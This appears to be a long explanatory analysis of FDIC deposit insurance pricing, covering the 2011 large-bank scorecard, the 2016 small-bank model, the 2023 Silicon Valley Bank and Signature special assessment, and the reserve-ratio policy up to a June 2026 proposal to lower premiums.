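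The FDIC's *Assessments, Large Bank Pricing* put the change into effect in April 2011. The rule lowered rates so that the larger base would raise about the same total as before. A rate of 2 basis points on the new base brought in roughly as much as 3 on the old one.

Two hypothetical banks each have $20 billion in assets and $2 billion in tangible equity. The first has $15 billion in domestic deposits and the second has $9 billion, with the rest of their funding coming from foreign deposits and borrowing. At 15 basis points of domestic deposits, the first would have owed $22.5 million and the second $13.5 million. At 10 basis points of the new base, which is assets minus tangible equity, each would owe $18 million.

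The FDIC estimated that the share of premiums paid by the 110 banks with at least $10 billion in assets would rise from about 70 percent to 79 percent. That figure includes the effect of the new risk formula for large banks. Of the 110 banks, 59 would pay less than before.

Some large banks objected that they had caused little of the fund's recent losses. That was a weak defense, because government support had kept some of the largest banks from failing. The senators' comparison was also a poor measure of risk, because a group of banks can hold 80 percent of the industry's assets and account for much more or much less than 80 percent of the insurer's expected losses.

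The FDIC's better argument for the new base was that, when a bank fails, the FDIC may be exposed to much more than the bank's earlier deposits would suggest. As a bank weakens, its uninsured depositors, foreign depositors and short-term lenders tend to leave, and the bank either uses up assets to repay them or replaces them with insured deposits and secured loans. Holders of long-term unsecured debt can't demand early repayment, so the FDIC kept the discount for that debt.

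The new base also removed most of the advantage of secured borrowing, and the FDIC dropped its surcharge on it. Large banks could no longer reduce their premiums by replacing domestic deposits with other funding. A Bank for International Settlements study, cited by Garnett and colleagues, found that these banks came to rely more on domestic deposits.

The FDIC added one new charge, for banks that hold other insured banks' long-term debt. A bank gets a discount for issuing such debt, but if another insured bank buys it, that bank bears the losses the debt absorbs. The FDIC therefore charged the buyer 50 basis points on the amount above 3 percent of its core capital, which roughly canceled the issuer's discount.

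### The scorecard for large banks

The 2011 rule abolished risk categories for large banks and gave each bank a score. The FDIC wanted premiums to rise when a bank took a risk, before any losses appeared. The rule also stopped using debt ratings from private agencies, as Dodd-Frank required.

The performance score estimates how well a bank would withstand stress. It runs from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean more risk. Examination ratings count for 30 percent, the bank's ability to withstand losses on its assets for 50 percent, and its ability to withstand a loss of funding for 20 percent.

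For each financial measure, the FDIC set one value that scores 0 and another that scores 100, with values in between scored in proportion. It chose most of these limits so that about a tenth of large banks had fallen beyond each one between 2000 and 2009. The table applies them to Bank A, an imaginary bank in the FDIC's rule. In the table, "capital" means core capital plus reserves for loan losses, except in the second row, which uses core capital alone.

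| Measure | Bank A | Value scoring 0 | Value scoring 100 | Bank A's score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average examination rating | 2.2 | none (a rating of 1 scores 25) | 3.5 | 50.6 | 30% |
| Core capital to assets | 6.98% | 13% | 6% | 86.0 | 5% |
| Higher-risk assets to capital | 162% | 0% | 135% | 100.0 | 17.5% |
| Core earnings to assets | 0.67% | 2% | 0% | 66.5 | 10% |
| Problem assets to capital | 114% | 7% | 100% | 100.0 | 17.5% |
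| Core deposits to liabilities | 60.25% | 87% | 5% | 32.6 | 12% |
| Liquid assets to likely withdrawals | 69.58% | 243% | 7% | 73.5 | 8% |

Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives Bank A a performance score of 70.92.

Higher-risk assets are construction loans, loans to heavily indebted companies, subprime consumer loans, and mortgages that let borrowers put off repayment or start with low payments. The FDIC also calculates a second measure of concentration and uses whichever gives the higher score. For the second measure, it divides the amount of each of seven kinds of lending by the bank's capital, multiplies by a weight based on past losses, and squares the result. Construction loans have a weight of 3 and ordinary first mortgages a weight of 0.5. A bank with construction loans worth twice its capital would add 36 to its total, while the same amount of first mortgages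 would add only 1. If the construction loans had grown by 80 percent or more in three years, the FDIC would multiply the 36 by 1.2. Congress had told the FDIC to consider concentrations in 1991, and twenty years later this measure made premiums depend directly on them.

The loss-severity score estimates what the FDIC would lose if the bank failed. The FDIC assumes that 58 percent of uninsured deposits leave, that insured deposits grow by 10 percent, and that capital falls to 2 percent of assets. It then assumes a loss on each kind of remaining asset, such as 38.2 percent on construction loans, 19.4 percent on first mortgages, and nothing on Treasury and federal agency securities. After secured lenders are paid, the model compares what is left with the bank's domestic deposits. Bank A's shortfall is 23.62 percent of its current domestic deposits. A shortfall of 28 percent scores 100, so Bank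 A scores 84.36.

The FDIC turns this score into a factor between 0.8 and 1.2 and multiplies the performance score by it:

factor = 0.8 + 0.005 × (84.36 − 5) = 1.197

total score = 70.92 × 1.197 = 84.9

The FDIC's published example switches to different scores at this stage, but its formulas apply equally well to the original ones. Any total below 30 counts as 30, and any total above 90 counts as 90. Under the rates that began in April 2011, a score of 30 meant 5 basis points and a score of 90 meant 35, with rates rising faster at higher scores:

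rate = 5 + 30 × (1.4245 × 0.849³ − 0.0385) = 30 basis points

If Bank A has $20 billion in assets, its core capital is about $1.4 billion and its premium base is $18.6 billion. It owes about $56 million a year before any adjustment for its debt or brokered deposits.

Bank A's average examination rating of 2.2 was close to satisfactory. If the FDIC had put only that rating through the same formula, the bank would have paid about 9 basis points, but the financial measures more than tripled its premium.

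Some banks thought loss severity should be able to change a bank's score by more than 20 percent in either direction. The FDIC was cautious because it had never put a full estimate of its losses into the formula before. Even within the limit, loss severity could change a bank's rate substantially, because rates rise steeply with the score. For a bank with a performance score of 60, the rate is about 9 basis points with the lowest loss severity factor and about 20 with the highest.

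The largest and most complicated banks have their own scorecard. It uses most of the same measures and adds others for trading risk, short-term borrowing, and how much the bank could lose if its biggest borrowers or trading partners defaulted.

### Room for judgment

The FDIC can move a large bank's total score up or down by as much as 15 points for risks that the scorecard misses. Subtracting 15 points from Bank A's score would cut the bank's rate to about 18 basis points and its bill to $34 million. Adding 15 points would raise its score to the 90-point limit, its rate to 35 basis points and its bill to $65 million. For a bank with a score of 40, adding 15 points would raise the rate by only about 4 basis points.

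Several banks called this power too subjective, and some wanted the FDIC to use it only to lower scores. The FDIC answered that many of these critics had also complained that the scorecard ignored lending standards and collateral, which are hard to capture in a formula. It promised not to adjust any scores until it had published guidelines, and to warn a bank before raising its score.

Discretion on this scale is hard to avoid when a formula covers so few banks, each with its own unusual risks. But it gives bankers another reason to hide problems, a concern from the 1990 study.

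### Testing the large-bank scorecard

The FDIC wanted to know whether the new measures would have identified the weakest large banks before the crisis. Few large banks had failed, so its analysts used their own judgment to rank all large banks by risk as of the end of 2009. They ranked banks that had failed or received major government support as the riskiest. The FDIC then used data from earlier years to check how much of the variation in this ranking each set of measures could explain.

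| Data from | Examination ratings alone | Measures in use in 2009–2010 | New scorecard measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 10% | 19% | 44% |
| 2006 | 13% | 21% | 46% |
| 2007 | 19% | 32% | 56% |
| 2008 | 40% | 48% | 67% |

The scorecard's biggest advantage came in 2005 and 2006, when a higher premium could still have discouraged some risky lending. But the FDIC had chosen the scorecard's measures with this ranking in mind, so they were bound to do well, and the analysts knew by the end of 2009 which banks had got into trouble. The test therefore shows that the scorecard could reproduce the FDIC's opinion of the last crisis, but it doesn't show whether the scorecard could predict the next one.

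A second test relied less on opinion. The FDIC counted a large bank as failed if it had closed, come close to failing or needed major government support by the end of 2009. The 12 percent of banks with the worst scores at the end of 2006 accounted for more than 60 percent of these failures. The scores therefore gave useful warning three years ahead, though about 40 percent of the failures were at banks with better scores. In a related test, capital, concentration, core deposits and examination ratings predicted failure better than the measures of earnings, problem assets and liquidity, which did not reliably predict it in several of the years.

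Bankers also pointed out that the scorecard would still be procyclical. The FDIC agreed that some measures were, but it expected the new system as a whole to be less procyclical than the old one.

### The 2016 model for small banks

By 2016 the FDIC had hundreds of recent small-bank failures to study, so it could predict failure directly instead of using downgrades as a substitute. It also looked three years ahead instead of one. The new model covers banks insured for at least five years. It uses capital, earnings, bad loans, foreclosed property, brokered deposits, examination ratings, asset growth above 10 percent a year, and an index that gives more weight to the kinds of loans that have lost the most money.

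The FDIC first proposed the model in 2015 and received 484 letters. In its revised proposal, the FDIC reported that most of them contained objections to the proposed treatment of reciprocal deposits, which banks exchange through a network so that a large customer's money is fully insured. The agency restored its earlier treatment of these deposits. Some bankers also wanted examination ratings to count for more.

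The FDIC abolished the four categories for these banks but used examiners' ratings to limit the rates the model could set. From the third quarter of 2016, a bank rated 1 or 2 paid between 3 and 16 basis points before adjustments. A bank rated 3 paid between 6 and 30, and a bank rated 4 or 5 paid at least 16. Under the previous schedule, the rates for sound small banks differed by only 4 basis points. A sound bank with a premium base of $1 billion could now save up to $1.3 million a year by becoming safer, compared with $400,000 before.

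To test the model, the FDIC ranked banks by predicted risk at the end of each year and checked which failed in the next three years. The accuracy ratio is 1 if every bank that failed had ranked as riskier than every bank that survived, and 0 if the ranking was no better than chance.

| Ranking at end of | Old method | 2016 model |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 2007 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 2008 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
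| 2009 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 2010 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 2011 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Given one bank that later failed and one that survived, the old method would have picked out the failure about 67 percent of the time in 2006, and the new model about 85 percent. From 2009 on, both were right at least 95 percent of the time, because the weak banks were already in obvious trouble. The old method was therefore good at recognizing weak banks but poor at spotting them early.

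### Fitting a formula to the last crisis

The comparison between the two figures for 2006 favors the new model. The FDIC built most of the old method in 2006 from data ending in 2005, so its 0.35 is close to a real forecast. But the FDIC estimated the new model using failures through 2014, including those it was supposed to predict. The new model's accuracy before the next crisis will probably be lower than 0.70.

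Some of the improvement should last, though. The new model drew on failures from the 1980s and early 1990s as well as those after 2007, and heavy real estate lending preceded many failures in both periods. A formula that charges for risky lending and rapid growth has a reasonable chance of working again, even if the next crisis starts in a different region or with a different kind of property.

The large-bank scorecard is based on weaker evidence. The FDIC chose the scorecard's measures by how well data from 2005 to 2008 matched a single ranking at the end of 2009, and the list of higher-risk assets closely matches the kinds of loans that went bad in those years. The FDIC conceded that any statistical analysis is "necessarily backward looking". It added the broader measure of concentration partly because the next failures might come from other kinds of lending.

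But even the broader measure covers only loans and private mortgage securities. It excludes government bonds, and the loss-severity model assumes that they lose nothing. The FDIC based its loss assumptions on valuations from 2009, when interest rates were very low and these bonds had held their value. For most large banks, the scorecard's only direct measure of the risk from rising interest rates is one of the six examination ratings, which makes up a tenth of the average rating and so about 3 percent of the performance score. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 after heavy losses on such bonds.

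## Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and the bill sent afterwards

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) mostly served technology startups and the funds that invested in them. Its assets nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, and it invested heavily in long-term government bonds and mortgage securities. When interest rates rose, these older, lower-paying bonds lost value. SVB lost at least $4.52 billion on them, according to *FDIC defeats $1.71 billion claim over Silicon Valley Bank collapse* (Stempel, 2026).

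Many of SVB's customers were businesses with far more than $250,000 in their accounts, so they had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. About 88 percent of SVB's deposits were uninsured when it failed, according to *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. At Signature Bank, a New York lender that also did business with cryptocurrency firms, the figure was 67 percent. Signature more than doubled in size over the same two years, while the typical bank in GAO's comparison group grew by a third.

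Depositors ran on both banks. California's regulator closed SVB on Friday, March 10, 2023, and New York's closed Signature that Sunday. The FDIC's *Options for Deposit Insurance Reform* (2023) warns that news now spreads faster and that customers can move money overnight and on weekends, which leaves regulators little time to step in.

### The exception for systemic risk

Since 1991 the FDIC has had to handle each failed bank in the way that costs its fund least, which usually rules out paying uninsured depositors in full. The law allows an exception if the cheapest method would seriously damage the economy or the financial system. Two thirds of the FDIC's board and two thirds of the Federal Reserve's must recommend the exception, and the Treasury secretary must approve it after consulting the president.

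On the weekend of March 11–12, 2023, the boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve voted unanimously to recommend a systemic risk exception, which would let the FDIC protect uninsured deposits at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) and Signature Bank. Several other banks with large uninsured deposits were already struggling to meet withdrawals, and the regulators feared that businesses cut off from their accounts would miss payrolls. The Treasury secretary approved the exception for both banks on March 12. The FDIC had been guaranteeing roughly $14 billion of SVB's deposits, and now it protected all $119 billion.

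The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) lists five earlier uses of the exception, all in 2008 and 2009, and none involved a bank the FDIC had already taken over. It also suggests that other banks might have withstood the withdrawals without the guarantee. GAO found that the guarantee probably helped calm the panic. But the Federal Reserve announced an emergency lending program the same day, so no one can separate the two effects.

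### What the scorecard could and could not price

It is unclear whether anyone has published the premium rates that SVB and Signature were paying before they failed, or the rate paid by First Republic, a third large bank that failed that May. GAO's explanation of the SVB and Signature failures covers growth, funding and management but doesn't mention premiums.

Premium rates at the time ranged from 5 to 32 basis points before adjustments. SVB and Signature together had $319 billion in assets, so their combined premium base was probably about $300 billion, on which they would have owed between $150 million and $960 million a year. The FDIC's latest estimate of the cost of protecting their uninsured depositors is $16.7 billion, equal to about 17 years of their premiums at the highest rate or 111 years at the lowest.

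Interest-rate risk affected a large bank's premium mainly through examiners' rating of its sensitivity to market risk. The capital measures captured little of this risk because banks of SVB's size could leave unrealized losses on many bonds out of their capital. If examiners had downgraded the market-risk rating from 2 to 4, the bank's performance score would have risen by less than 2 points. For a bank with a score of 50, that would add about half a basis point to the premium rate, or $10 million a year on a premium base of $200 billion.

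The scorecard did measure the risk of losing deposits, but badly. Under the 2011 rule, "core" deposits included uninsured money in checking accounts, so much of the money most likely to be withdrawn in a run counted as stable funding. The measure of liquid assets assumed that a bank under stress would lose 10 percent of its uninsured deposits and 5 percent of its insured ones. For SVB, which had about $175 billion in deposits at the end of 2022, that came to about $16 billion. But the loss-severity part of the same scorecard assumed that 58 percent of uninsured deposits would leave before a bank failed, or about $90 billion in SVB's case.

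Unlike the model for small banks, the large-bank scorecard had no general measure of rapid growth. For most large banks, it included growth only in certain kinds of lending. SVB paid premiums on a larger base as it grew, but the scorecard did not count its growth as a risk.

The score accounted for poor management through examiners' ratings. But FDIC examiners missed several chances to lower Signature's management rating, according to an outside review described in ABA Banking Journal's *Third-party review finds faults in FDIC supervision of Signature Bank* (2023). GAO notes that the FDIC had repeatedly found weaknesses in Signature's planning for a cash shortage since 2018, but premiums could reflect these problems only if examiners lowered the ratings.

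A direct charge for uninsured deposits would have singled out both banks years before they failed. From 2018 to 2022, uninsured deposits ranged from 70 to 80 percent of assets at SVB and from 63 to 82 percent at Signature. The median at similar banks was between 31 and 41 percent. The right measure is easy to pick after a crisis, but this one required no forecasting because large banks already reported their uninsured deposits to regulators.

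### A charge on uninsured deposits

When the government uses the exception, the law requires the FDIC to recover the loss through one or more special assessments. It can choose which banks pay and may consider who benefited. The FDIC's board voted 3–2 in May 2023 to propose a charge based on uninsured deposits, as ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC announces details of deposit insurance special assessment* (2023) reports.

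The FDIC issued the final rule, *Special Assessment Pursuant to Systemic Risk Determination* (2023), in November. It charged each banking organization (a bank, or a group of banks with the same parent company) 3.36 basis points a quarter on its uninsured deposits above $5 billion, as reported for December 31, 2022. The FDIC planned to collect the charge for eight quarters, starting with the first quarter of 2024.

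The FDIC (2023) expected 114 organizations to pay, including 48 with more than $50 billion in assets, and the thousands of smaller banks paid nothing. Under the May proposal, organizations with more than $50 billion would have paid over 95 percent of the total, according to the Wisconsin Bankers Association.

Suppose a bank had $20 billion in uninsured deposits at the end of 2022:

($20 billion − $5 billion) × 0.0336% = $5.04 million a quarter

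A bank with $20 billion in uninsured deposits paid about $5 million a quarter for seven quarters. The FDIC cut the rate to 2.97 basis points for the eighth, so the bank paid about $4.5 million that quarter and $39.7 million in total. A bank with $5 billion in uninsured deposits owed nothing, however risky it was, and the bank with $20 billion got no discount for strong capital or a good examination rating.

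The bank's bill would have been the same even if half of its uninsured deposits had left in March 2023. *FDIC Finalizes Special Assessment*, a post in the newsletter bankregblog, reports that some banks objected and asked for deposits to be measured at a later date, but the FDIC refused. A bank that had lost half of its uninsured deposits was presumably among those that most needed the panic to stop. Using a date before the rescue also meant that no bank could cut its bill by moving deposits once it knew about the charge.

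Banks could still correct the figures they had reported, and corrections made between the proposal and the final rule reduced the total deposits subject to the charge. *FDIC Special Assessment for March 2023 Bank Failures* (2023), by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, explains that the FDIC raised the yearly rate from about 12.5 to 13.4 basis points partly for this reason. Later corrections increased the total again. The FDIC checked banks' reports for accuracy, a sensible precaution when a bank can save money by reporting a lower number.

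### How the estimated loss changed

The FDIC will not know the final loss until it finishes selling the two banks' assets and settling the claims against them. The table shows its estimates of the part of that loss that the special assessment must recover. The figure for the end of 2023 comes from adding back the reductions reported in *Fourth Quarter 2025 CFO Report to the Board* (Gentry, 2025).

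| Date | Estimated cost of protecting uninsured depositors ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | 15.8 |
| November 2023 | 16.3 |
| End of 2023 | about 20.5 |
| March 2024 | 19.2 |
| September 2025 | 16.7 |

The estimate rose by about 25% within weeks of the final rule. In 2024 the FDIC expected to need payments for two extra quarters. That March, it estimated the total loss on the two banks at $22.5 billion, of which the fund itself would bear $3.3 billion.

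The estimate then fell, most recently because assets the FDIC had kept from the failed banks performed better than expected. By December 2025 the FDIC expected the original rate to collect about $250 million too much, so it lowered the final payment and dropped the extra quarters. It also promised to deduct any remaining excess from the same banks' regular premiums, or to send them one more bill if it collected too little.

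The largest remaining uncertainty was a lawsuit over $1.71 billion that SVB's former parent company had on deposit at the bank. The trust that took over the company's claims wanted the money back, and the FDIC had counted the full amount as a loss. In a January letter for the American Bankers Association, Kleinpaste (2026) asked for further cuts to the special assessment because the loss estimates were falling and uncertain. The association also wanted the FDIC to postpone or sharply reduce that quarter's payment, according to FindKnowDo's *ABA Asks FDIC to Reduce "Special Assessments" for the Deposit Insurance Fund*.

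On August 28, 2026, a federal judge rejected the trust's claim. If the ruling stands and the other estimates don't change, the loss will fall to about $15 billion and the banks will be due back about a tenth of what they paid. The bank in the example would save about $4.1 million on its regular premiums. But the FDIC will deduct that amount only after the case ends in a settlement or a judgment that no one can appeal.

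One advantage of charging banks after the failures was better information. An insurer setting a premium in 2021 would have had to guess both the chance that the two banks would fail and the cost if they did. By 2024 the FDIC had only the cost left to estimate, and its estimate still changed by billions of dollars.

### Did the right banks pay?

The FDIC argued that large and regional banks, especially those with large uninsured deposits, had been the most vulnerable to runs and so benefited most from the rescue. This is a reasonable argument for exempting small banks. A rural bank whose customers were nearly all insured was unlikely to face a run like SVB's, and charging every bank equally would have made that rural bank help pay to protect venture capital funds.

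The argument is weaker for the largest banks. GAO found that deposits at the 25 largest commercial banks rose in the week of the failures, while smaller banks lost deposits. Some giant banks may therefore have gained customers from the panic, though a worse panic could have hurt them too. The largest banks also paid for a guarantee that their depositors may have needed least, since many people already expected the government to rescue a giant bank. But that expectation had long helped these banks attract uninsured deposits, and they had not paid a separate fee for it.

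The depositors of the two failed banks benefited more than any surviving bank. These depositors had roughly $164 billion above the insurance limit, and the exception saved them from losing about 10 cents on each of those dollars, based on the latest estimate. They paid nothing for this, because the law lets the FDIC recover the money only from banks and their parent companies.

The strongest objection is that SVB and Signature never paid for the coverage their uninsured depositors received. The Congressional Research Service points out that if insurance had officially covered all deposits, both banks would have helped build a fund large enough to cover them. Instead, the surviving banks paid afterwards. They had also chosen to rely on uninsured deposits, but they could not have known that this would later cost them 26.5 basis points.

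Banks already paid some premiums on uninsured deposits, because the premium base includes the assets those deposits fund. But the FDIC had set its rates assuming that uninsured depositors would normally share the losses, and Congress had set the fund's minimum size as a percentage of insured deposits only.

The FDIC did not use the exception for First Republic, where it expected to lose about $13 billion, according to Politico Pro's *How big banks would pay for SVB and Signature failures*. That loss fell on the fund, which all banks support through their regular premiums. Small banks therefore shared the cost of First Republic's failure, but not the cost of protecting uninsured depositors at SVB and Signature. The special assessment was probably fairer than charging the fund, provided the government was going to protect all depositors anyway.

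### What a later charge can discourage

The special assessment came too late to influence SVB, but it might influence other banks if they expect the same charge after the next rescue. Suppose the bank with $20 billion in uninsured deposits expects one such charge every 15 years. Its expected cost is about $2.6 million a year. Moving $15 billion into longer-term bonds that yielded half a percentage point more would earn it an extra $75 million a year. The charge would be the same whichever bonds it bought, so it gives the bank no reason to choose safer ones.

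At most, the charge discourages banks from relying on large uninsured deposits. Even that effect is uncertain, because the FDIC could choose a different base for the next charge, and a bank that takes enough risk to fail will no longer exist to pay it.

The advantage of charging the same rate in advance is that SVB and Signature would have paid while they were still open. Together they had $231 billion in uninsured deposits in 2022. At 13.4 basis points a year on the amount above the exemption, they would have paid about $300 million a year in total. But this premium would not have discouraged SVB's bond purchases either. To discourage them, the FDIC would have needed to charge more when a bank combined deposits that could be withdrawn overnight with assets that would lose value if interest rates rose.

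Protecting all deposits can also increase moral hazard among banks and depositors, according to academic studies that GAO reviewed. Charging banks afterwards does little to make depositors more careful, because depositors keep the whole benefit unless their banks pass on the cost. But the government let SVB's and Signature's shareholders and bondholders take losses, so investors in other banks still have reason to monitor those banks.

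Lawsuits can reach the people who chose the risk. The judge who rejected the parent company's claim found that SVB's chief financial officer, treasurer and others had negligently taken too much interest-rate and liquidity risk, with the board's encouragement. The FDIC is also suing 17 former executives and directors for billions of dollars. A bank's managers may worry more about being sued personally than about a charge that their surviving competitors would pay. But the ruling on the parent's claim came almost three and a half years after the failure, and the $1.71 billion at stake was only about a tenth of the cost of protecting the uninsured depositors.

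## The two percent target and the pressure to lower premiums, 2010 to 2026

In October 2010, while the fund was still in deficit, the FDIC proposed a plan for managing it over the following decades. The fund had dropped below zero in both banking crises since 1980, and each time banks had paid high premiums when they could least afford them. The FDIC wanted a fund large enough to stay above zero in another such crisis, and premiums that stayed moderate throughout. It also wanted the rules in place soon, because "memories of the last two crises will fade" and it expected calls for lower premiums and bigger dividends to follow.

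The Dodd-Frank Act had made such a plan possible three months earlier. It removed the 1.5 percent cap on the FDIC's target for the reserve ratio, ended the dividends that the 2006 law required once the ratio passed 1.35 percent, and let the FDIC decide whether to pay dividends when the ratio was above 1.5 percent. It also raised the minimum target from 1.15 to 1.35 percent.

### A simulated fund, 1950 to 2010

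FDIC staff simulated an insurance fund over the sixty years from 1950. They used the FDIC's actual losses, expenses and premium base, and assumed the fund earned interest on a typical mix of Treasury securities. They then calculated the steady average premium that would have kept the balance above zero through both crises. That premium depended heavily on what the FDIC did with the money in good years.

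| Policy when the fund is large | Average rate needed (basis points of domestic deposits) | Ratio before the 1980s crisis | Ratio before the 2008 crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 7.44 | 2.48% | 2.03% |
| Pay out everything above 1.5% | 21.96 | at most 1.5% | at most 1.5% |
| Pay out a quarter of the excess above 2%, and half above 2.5% | 8.45 | 2.24% | 1.98% |
| Cut rates by a quarter at 2%, and by half at 2.5% | 8.47 | 2.31% | 2.01% |

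Banks nominally paid a flat rate of 8.33 basis points from 1935 to 1989, more than the 7.44 in the first row. On these figures, the old rate was high enough. The fund ran short because the FDIC gave back more than half of the premiums for thirty years and later charged most banks nothing for a decade.

Paying out everything above 1.5 percent nearly triples the rate, because the fund is too small when each crisis begins and premiums have to make up the shortfall. In some good years, banks on average would have received more in dividends than they paid in premiums.

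The FDIC chose the last policy in the table. It needed almost the same rate as the limited dividends in the third row but made banks' costs steadier. The agency also worried that a dividend close to a bank's whole premium would weaken the FDIC's ability to charge for risk. A rate cut avoids this problem if it lowers every bank's rate by the same number of basis points. In the proposed schedules, the lowest rate fell from 8 to 6 to 4 basis points as the fund grew, and the highest fell from 40 to 38 to 36, so the gap stayed at 32.

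The FDIC also derived the 2 percent target from the simulation. It described 2 percent as the minimum needed to withstand a crisis like the last two, and said it was not a cap. It expected the fund to reach the target in 2027. At the planned rates, an empty fund would have taken 25 years to reach it.

Two percent may be too low. Two crises are a small sample, and the staff used hindsight to choose rates that only just kept the balance positive. They also left out the losses of the separate fund for savings institutions. Including those losses would have required a much higher ratio. The losses after 2008 would also have been larger if taxpayers had not supported the biggest banks. On the other hand, the target is meant to prevent a negative balance, which is a stricter goal than being able to pay depositors. The FDIC kept paying them during the seven quarters, from late 2009 to early 2011,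 when the fund was below zero.

At a meeting the FDIC held in September 2010, bank executives and trade groups all said they preferred steady, predictable premiums to high ones during a crisis.

### The surcharge on large banks

Congress gave the FDIC until September 2020 to raise its reserve ratio to 1.35 percent, and required it to charge the cost of going above 1.15 percent to banks with at least $10 billion in assets. The ratio passed 1.15 percent in the second quarter of 2016. Regular premium rates then fell automatically, as the FDIC had planned, and larger banks began paying a surcharge of 4.5 basis points a year on the part of their premium base above $10 billion.

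A bank with a base of $50 billion paid an extra $18 million a year:

($50 billion − $10 billion) × 0.045% = $18 million

The surcharge was the same for safe and risky banks, so it did nothing to discourage risk. It helped raise the ratio to 1.36 percent in September 2018, two years before the deadline, and then ended. Small banks received about $765 million in credits for the part of the increase that their regular premiums had paid for.

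### Below the minimum without a wave of failures

In the first half of 2020 the reserve ratio fell from 1.41 to 1.30 percent, even though the fund grew, because insured deposits rose by about an eighth. Households and businesses were saving more during the pandemic, partly out of government payments. In September the FDIC adopted a restoration plan that gave the fund eight years to recover, and left premium rates unchanged, hoping that deposit growth would return to normal.

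| Date | Reserve ratio |
|---|---|
| December 2019 | 1.41% |
| June 2020 | 1.30% |
| March 2022 | 1.23% |
| June 2023 | 1.10% |
| June 2024 | 1.21% |
| June 2025 | 1.36% |
| December 2025 | 1.42% |
| June 2026 | 1.48% |

In early 2022 the deposits were still in the banks. In October the FDIC raised every bank's rate by 2 basis points, starting in January 2023, and said the increase would last until the ratio reached 2 percent. Bankers' groups objected that deposit growth, not losses, had lowered the ratio and that it would recover by the 2028 deadline without higher premiums. They also warned that the increase would leave less money for lending as the economy slowed. The FDIC answered that it was better to raise rates while banks were earning well than risk having to raise them in a downturn.

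Silicon Valley Bank failed ten weeks after the increase took effect. The bank failures of 2023 lowered the reserve ratio to 1.10 percent, even though a special assessment covered the cost of protecting uninsured depositors. The ratio was back above the minimum by June 2025, three years early. According to RegReport's *2% designated reserve ratio continued for FDIC insurance fund* (2025), the fund grew by $16.1 billion to $145.3 billion in the year to June 2025, mainly from premiums.

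Luck also helped. RegReport's two ratios and balances imply that insured deposits did not grow that year. If they had grown by 5 percent, the ratio would have been about 1.30 percent.

The 2022 increase was worth roughly $4.4 billion a year, assuming an average premium base of $22 trillion. Without it, the fund would have been about $11 billion smaller in June 2025, and the ratio would have been 1.26 percent, rising to about 1.34 percent a year later. So the bankers were probably right that the fund could have met its deadline at the old rates, even after the loss on First Republic. But the FDIC could not have known that in 2022, and if it had waited until the following spring, it would have been raising premiums during a panic.

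### The proposal of June 2026

The ratio kept rising, and on June 25, 2026, the FDIC proposed to lower premiums. Its three board members voted unanimously, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC proposes to adjust assessment methodologies, rate schedules* (2026). FDIC's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Assessments Thresholds, Rate Schedules, and Adjustments* (2026) sets out the main terms:

- Small banks' rates would fall by 2 basis points and large banks' by 1, as long as the ratio is below 2 percent.
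- Large banks could save up to 1 more basis point by preparing for their own failure.
- The line between small and large banks would move from $10 billion to $30 billion in assets, with an adjustment for inflation every four years.

The FDIC estimated that banks would pay a total of about $4 billion less a year. That is about 1.2 percent of their profits, which were about $333 billion in the four quarters to September 2026, based on figures in FRED's *Income and Expense* (2026).

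For small banks, the cut exactly reverses the 2022 increase. With a premium base of $1 billion, the safest banks would each pay $300,000 a year instead of $500,000, and the riskiest would each pay $3 million instead of $3.2 million. Both groups would save $200,000 per bank, so becoming riskier would still raise a bank's premium by as much as it does now.

Moving the threshold matters more for how the FDIC measures risk, because it would transfer 76 banks from the large-bank scorecard to the statistical model for small banks. That model charges for rapid growth, which the scorecard mostly leaves out. But it doesn't measure how easily a bank could meet withdrawals or estimate what the FDIC would lose if the bank failed. Consumer prices have risen by roughly 60 percent since the FDIC began using the $10 billion threshold for its pricing formulas in 2007, so inflation alone would justify raising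 it to about $16 billion, not $30 billion.

### A discount for being easier to sell

When a large bank fails, the FDIC has to find a buyer fast, often over a weekend, and bidders want to see the bank's records first. Under the proposal, a large bank would save half a basis point by showing that it can quickly fill a virtual data room, a secure online store for those records. It would save another half point by giving the FDIC access to its internal systems or outside service providers. For a bank with a premium base of $200 billion, the full discount would be worth $20 million a year.

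A bank earns this discount by doing a specific thing that the FDIC can check, whereas most of the FDIC's formula depends on a bank's condition, which is partly a matter of luck. The FDIC justified the discount on the grounds that it expects to lose less if a prepared bank fails.

The size of the discount is harder to defend. If a bank has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year, 1 basis point is a fair discount only if the preparation cuts the FDIC's loss by 10 percent of the premium base:

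0.1% × 10% = 0.01%, or 1 basis point

The failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature together cost about 7 percent of their combined base, so preparation would have to save more than the full cost of those two failures. For a bank with a 1 in 100 chance of failing, preparation would need to save only 1 percent of the base, which is plausible. Giving every large bank the same discount is therefore probably too generous to the safe ones, but it may still be worthwhile if it gets banks to prepare.

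On the same day, the board proposed to relax the rules that require large banks to submit plans for their own failure. Sullivan & Cromwell's *FDIC Proposes Revisions to Insured Depository Institution Resolution Planning Rule* (2026) calls the reduction in the rules' scope significant. Under the two proposals, the FDIC would require less preparation for failure and would instead pay for some of it.

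### The case for the cut

Travis Hill, the FDIC's chairman, argued in a speech on June 9 that premiums "take funds away from lending and investing in the real economy". The money goes into Treasury securities, so banks are in effect lending it to the government. Bloomberg's *FDIC’s Hill Plans Cuts to Bank Deposit Insurance Fund Fees* (2026) reports that Hill also called the reserve ratio, then 1.43 percent, the highest in decades. Hill said the FDIC would keep its 2 percent target but take longer to reach it.

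Lower premiums would increase lending, but only slightly. A $4 billion cut would support about $29 billion of loans in an industry with roughly $26 trillion of assets, based on the FDIC's 2000 estimate of how much premiums reduce lending.

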